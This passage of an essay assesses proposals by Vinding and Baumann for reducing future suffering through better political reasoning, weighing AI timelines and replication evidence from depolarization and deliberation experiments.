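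Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes something similar in the debate about AI risk. He says that some of the least sensible voices dominated it in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. In his account, this made a backlash inevitable, and the issue became polarized and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company with a stake in how governments regulate AI, so his judgment of which voices were sensible is not neutral. But Fisher, in *Liberty by Design* (2025), also observed that discussion of AI policy had quickly become "politically coded".

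The two main US parties have not split cleanly over AI regulation, however. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Senators who agree that states should be free to regulate may still want very different rules, since one may be worried about jobs and another about children.

Republicans also disagree among themselves. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court, and some Republicans objected.

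The issue is therefore contested, but not yet split cleanly along party lines. Loyalty signaling gets stronger once people know which position belongs to their side, so people who want to prevent s-risks have a reason to look for supporters in both parties now, while members of either party can agree with them at little risk of seeming disloyal.

### What if AI comes first?

Vinding thinks people are unlikely to pursue his project on a large scale any time soon, and he expects slow, gradual change. Baumann suggests judging present efforts by how well society will be working in 2100. He notes that voting reform has a centuries-long history in the United Kingdom, yet elections to Westminster are still winner-take-all. In a footnote, he acknowledges the objection that transformative AI might arrive soon and that it may make more sense to focus on that.

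The plans of AI companies make the objection serious. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target may slip, but AI that can do AI research could speed up everything that follows. Vinding's second model, in which economic growth around 2040 still roughly follows existing trends, would leave much more time.

Constitutional reform is slow by comparison. New Zealand held its first proportional election in 1996, ten years after a royal commission recommended the change. A country that started the same process now would finish in 2036, eight years after OpenAI's target date. Someone who sees an even chance that transformative AI will arrive before the reform should roughly halve the value they place on the reform's effect on AI, but that would not rule out a reform that was otherwise very promising.

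Vinding's partial answer is that the small communities where he expects better norms to take hold first can change sooner than a whole electorate. He is writing about political norms in general, but if the same is true of AI companies, regulators and research groups, better reasoning could affect important decisions within a few years. However, these organizations face commercial and military competition, which better reasoning will not remove.

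He also questions whether fast scenarios deserve priority. In a slow scenario, people have more time to learn what works, so their efforts may be more likely to succeed. This is a reason to keep some people working on slow scenarios, but it gets weaker as those scenarios become less likely.

Another reply is that politics is already shaping AI. In *Making AI Political*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) points out that leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. He calls the concentration of power one of the most obvious political issues, because the largest models are expensive to develop. Governments can also slow AI development, so the time available depends partly on politics.

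Anton Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that good AI policy requires a political system that can identify sound policies and carry them out. He worries that AI will disrupt that system, for example through conflict over jobs. That is a reason to improve politics before the disruption begins, though the disruption may also undo gains in political culture.

Anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years should probably prioritize Vinding's proposals differently. Legislators can restrict how governments use AI, or ban deliberate attempts to build suffering machines, without changing the constitution. Proportional representation and better public debate would take longer, so their effect on AI depends much more on whether progress is as gradual as Vinding expects.

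## Can political reasoning be improved, and would the effect last?

What better politics could achieve before advanced AI arrives also depends on whether anyone knows how to improve politics. When Vinding published his book in 2022, he could cite experiments in which people became more moderate or changed their minds. Researchers have since repeated or extended the most encouraging experiments, with less hopeful results than he had reason to expect.

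### What happened to the evidence in the book

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a policy would work. People realized they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting a policy had no such effect. Vinding uses the result to argue that people are more ignorant about politics than they realize.

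Only half of this finding has held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the original experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but their positions stayed just as extreme. FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, also lists a 2023 paper by Walker and colleagues in which explaining a policy made people's positions more extreme.

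Vinding's point about ignorance still holds, but a proposed easy way to moderate people's views probably doesn't work. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. This counts somewhat against the two-step ideal, in which people defend their values. But Vinding also wants them to consider the best arguments against those values, which these experiments did not test.

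Vinding's main evidence that people can reason better about politics comes from the political scientist James Fishkin, who invites representative samples of the public to discuss policy with one another and with experts. Vinding reports that 70 percent of participants changed their minds. That number is hard to interpret without a control group, because some people answer a survey question differently the second time even if they haven't discussed it.

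Fishkin's later experiment, America in One Room, did have a control group. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read briefing materials that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. The control group was 844 people who answered nearly the same survey questions without attending.

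The two parties were at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals discussed. By the end of the weekend, their average positions had moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Some shifts among Republicans on immigration and among Democrats on redistribution were as large as 40 percentage points. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) also reported a large drop in affective polarization.

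Ten months later, the participants had moved most of the way back to their old positions. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear once they compared participants with the control group. But participants still followed the 2020 campaign more closely, knew more about which party controlled each chamber of Congress, and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing.

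In October 2020, participants also planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater engagement and note that the weekend had moved participants to the right on economic policy. Even so, a gap that large could make Republican politicians reluctant to fund such events.

Fishkin and colleagues point out that fading matters less if a government only wants advice. Participants then need to think carefully only while they are deciding, as jurors do, and it matters little if they later return to their old views. Deliberation could therefore improve particular decisions. Vinding's larger hope, a change in political culture, would require the effects to last.

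### How long does goodwill toward the other party last?

Most experiments in this field try to reduce dislike between supporters of opposing parties. The largest, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel et al., 2024), tested short online treatments on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans, and 23 of the 25 reduced dislike. The average reduction across all 25 was 5 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers equate with about eight years of the recent rise in dislike. The most effective treatment, a video of British people bonding despite their political disagreements, reduced it by 10.5 points.

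The treatments also changed behavior. Participants received 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away an average of 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents.

Two weeks later, only about a third of the effect on dislike remained among the treatments the researchers followed up. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) found a similar pattern in a combined analysis of 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three quarters of it disappeared within a week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*. The researchers also found that giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them, didn't make the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

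The effects of conversations with AI also seem to fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people who chatted with an AI playing a supporter of the other party felt 9.75 points warmer toward that party than people who chatted about cats and dogs. About a quarter of the effect remained after a week. In an exploratory analysis, it lasted best among the more extreme partisans, who are probably the most important people to reach.

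Changing what people see every day might keep the effect from fading. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers rearranged people's social media feeds, for example by promoting posts that showed nuance and compassion over posts that expressed outrage or made threats. Across all the versions tested, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If feelings vary as much as they did in Voelkel and colleagues' control group, that is about half a point on a 100-point scale. The researchers report that this is possible without losing users' engagement, so platforms could keep doing it, but the benefit for each person is tiny.

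### Does reducing dislike protect democracy?

For the argument about s-risks, goodwill between parties matters mainly if it makes people less willing to support dangerous leaders or violence. Voelkel and colleagues measured these attitudes separately, so they could check whether the treatments that most reduced dislike also most reduced support for undemocratic behavior. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two effects rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

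| Attitude | Correlation with the effect on dislike | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 | 42% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 | 53% |

Reducing dislike had no predictable effect on support for violence, and three of the treatments that reduced dislike increased support for undemocratic practices. One of these three, the second most effective treatment for dislike, told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of conflict. Academics who study polarization had predicted a correlation of 0.46 between reductions in dislike and reductions in support for both undemocratic practices and violence.

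The result for candidates is more encouraging, and it bears on Graham and Svolik's finding that few voters desert an undemocratic candidate from their own party. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* concludes from earlier experiments that reducing dislike does not reduce support for such candidates. But in Voelkel and colleagues' study, only the four treatments that reduced dislike the most significantly reduced that support, so the earlier treatments may have been too weak to show an effect. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike affects votes more than principles. Abandoning an undemocratic candidate helps the other party, which is easier for voters to accept if they don't hate that party.

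Correcting false beliefs about political opponents worked better than making people like those opponents. In the treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, participants learned how few people in the other party supported such practices. Participants' own support fell by 5.8 points, perhaps because people who expect their opponents to cheat feel justified in cheating first. The next best treatment, a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, reduced that support by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video included footage of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest.

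This suggests that people who share Vinding's aims should directly target dangerous beliefs and behavior. Friendliness between parties still helps cooperation, since treatments that reduced dislike also tended to reduce opposition to working with the other party.

### Better debate may not change anyone's opinion

Vinding's advice is mostly about how people argue. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested something close to this advice on 1,766 people in the United States and 1,537 in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote down a political opinion and their reasons for it. An AI model then wrote a counterargument, and the researchers randomly varied whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or rude, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether it mentioned a party.

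A counterargument that was respectful, nonpartisan, based on evidence and open to compromise had an estimated 47 percent chance of getting a high-quality reply, compared with 24 percent for one with none of these features. Respect made the largest difference, raising the chance by nine percentage points. Evidence and openness to compromise helped even when the tone was rude. Evidence and respect also made people more open to other viewpoints, but the researchers found no sign that anyone's political attitudes changed.

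Respectful debate that leaves opinions unchanged is not necessarily a failure. People can cooperate without agreeing, and it would be worrying if one polite message could change someone's politics, because a polite message can also be wrong. Rasmussen, in the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), calls a more respectful debate culture "in itself a democratic gain". But Vinding also wants evidence to influence which policies people support, so opinions have to change at some point.

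More demanding methods may help with that. *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) gave people an incentive to learn facts about gun control. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) had people argue for the side they opposed, either in writing or in a debate. Writing produced the largest immediate increase in goodwill, but the increase that lasted until the follow-up came mainly from debating. Shifts in people's positions lasted with both methods. Arguing the other side addresses a weakness Vinding describes, that partisans misrepresent their opponents' views even when researchers pay them to be accurate.

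Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also found that replies tended to copy the style of the message. Copying might help better norms spread from one community to another, as Vinding hopes, but a simple calculation suggests that copying alone wouldn't spread them far or keep a conversation civil for long. Suppose each reply influences the next one as strongly as the AI's message influenced the first. A good message raises the chance of a good first reply by 23 percentage points, so it would raise the chance of a good second reply by about 5 points (0.23 × 0.23) and of a good third reply by about 1 point.

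Vinding's answer is social approval, which none of these experiments tested. They treated individuals for a few minutes or a weekend, while he wants communities to reward fairness for years. He expected that making people aware of their biases would achieve little by itself, so the fading effects do not refute him. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood also conclude that lasting progress will probably require changes in incentives and in how political leaders behave. That agreement does not show that any particular method works, and a long-term trial in real communities would be far more informative than another short online treatment.

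### Is there anything useful left to do?

Baumann takes seriously the objection that political dysfunction is a well-known problem, so people may already have found any easy solutions. He adds that parties in power often benefit from the current rules and will block attempts to change them.

He replies that many people work on politics, but their incentives may not favor solving the problems that matter most. His impression is that supporters of voting reform often pick a favorite method and then collect one-sided arguments for it, while academics with more careful proposals may have no political platform.

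The megastudy offers some support for both sides. Its organizers received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries, which suggests that the field is not neglected. But the submitters most often aimed to reduce dislike, and far fewer earlier studies had tried to reduce support for undemocratic behavior, so a newcomer could still contribute by working on the latter. This does not help with constitutional reforms that incumbents want to block.

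It may also be hard to build a movement around reason. *Book review* (2023), a sympathetic blog post about *Reasoned Politics*, argues that rationality does not give most people the sense of belonging that holds a political group together. Vinding doesn't need a mass movement at first, because he hopes to begin with communities that already value open-mindedness. But the objection becomes more serious once those norms have to spread to people who get more from belonging to a party than from being right.

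The reviewer also proposed reversing the two steps, because facts tend to provoke less emotion than values. Vinding kept his order but suggested adding a "step 0", in which people learn about common biases.

The book has received little published criticism. Vinding's page for it includes praise from several writers, including the political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld and Tiago Santos, whose work on parliamentary government Vinding uses. Because authors choose such endorsements, the praise is little evidence of how skeptics would judge the argument.

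### Reforms can make things worse

Experts disagree about which voting method is best. Baumann blames this partly on a lack of good studies, but he thinks the deeper problem is that politics is too complex for anyone to foresee every way a reform might backfire. The treatments that reduced dislike but increased support for undemocratic practices are a small example of an intervention backfiring.

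Vinding also warns that it can be risky to assume we know better than political traditions, because they may have functions that nobody understands. In a similar case, people in the Americas who relied on corn traditionally mixed it with ash or burned seashells, which made its vitamin B3 digestible. They didn't know why they did this, and anyone who skipped the step would have felt fine at first and become ill much later.

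The usual reply is to test reforms on a small scale and keep them easy to reverse. This is sensible, but it works best when harm appears quickly. A short trial would have missed the danger of untreated corn, and it could also miss a slow loss of trust in elections. Baumann suggests that existing democracies may be quite good by historical standards. If he is right, preventing them from getting worse is a safer goal than redesigning them, which fits Vinding's decision to put protecting liberal democracy first.

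### Better politics for whom?

Baumann's worry that efficient governments could serve poor values also applies to better public debate, since most voters may still ignore animals and artificial minds. Vinding replies that his first step is for people to examine those values.

It is unclear whether improving political reasoning would make people care more about other beings. The experiments on polarization mostly measured how people feel about other voters and about democracy. America in One Room covered the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Some of the most effective treatments appealed to a shared American identity, which gives people no obvious reason to care about animals or machines.

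Baumann lists moral circle expansion, or extending moral concern to more beings, as another promising way to improve the future. Someone who accepts the objection could therefore work on both moral circle expansion and reducing polarization, but should not assume that progress on polarization will also help animals.

### Charity toward people who reject democracy

Vinding advises people to interpret their opponents generously. *The Problem with Polarization Research in an Age of Extremism* warns that this kind of advice can help authoritarian movements. The paper distinguishes conflict between groups that accept election results and civil rights from conflict that one group stirs up to undermine those results and rights. If researchers treat the second kind as ordinary disagreement, calls for civility may discourage people from resisting a real threat.

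Vinding tells people to assume good faith "unless we have clear evidence to the contrary", so his rule does not require anyone to trust a leader who openly refuses to accept elections. But partisans are bad at judging when this exception applies. By his own account, they see the other side negatively before they have had time to think. Voelkel and colleagues' most effective treatment against undemocratic practices worked by correcting exaggerated beliefs about what opponents supported, which suggests that many people would use the exception too often.

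It would be safer to base the exception on specific acts, such as refusing to leave office after losing, and to apply the same standard to both parties. People can oppose a leader who does this and still be charitable toward that leader's voters, many of whom may not support what the leader did.

### Nobody can foresee effects over centuries

The most basic objection is that we may have no idea whether a political reform will increase or reduce suffering in the distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. A more cooperative world might avoid terrible wars, but it might also colonize space sooner and create many more beings who could suffer.

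Suppose a reform reduces future suffering by some amount with probability p, and otherwise increases it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 2p − 1 times that amount, which is a fifth of the amount at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5. Vinding and Baumann therefore need some reason to think that good effects are more likely than bad ones, but they don't need to be confident in their forecasts.

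Vinding responds to this uncertainty by using proxies, and Baumann by focusing on how well society will be working in 2100. Both approaches are reasonable if cooperation and concern for suffering tend to help in many futures. A skeptic can reply that we still have to guess whether a more cooperative society in 2100 would mean less suffering in 3000.

No experiment can resolve that skeptic's doubt. But the same doubt applies to every other attempt to influence the distant future, so it is no reason to abandon politics for another long-term cause. It does strengthen the case for helping beings who are suffering now, and for preferring political reforms that would also do some good within a few years.

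Baumann counts preventing excessive polarization and malevolent leaders among the most important areas for reducing s-risks. But he thinks improving the political system is a top priority only if people can identify convincing reforms that are "tractable and robustly positive". So far, neither the short treatments nor proportional representation clearly meets both conditions.
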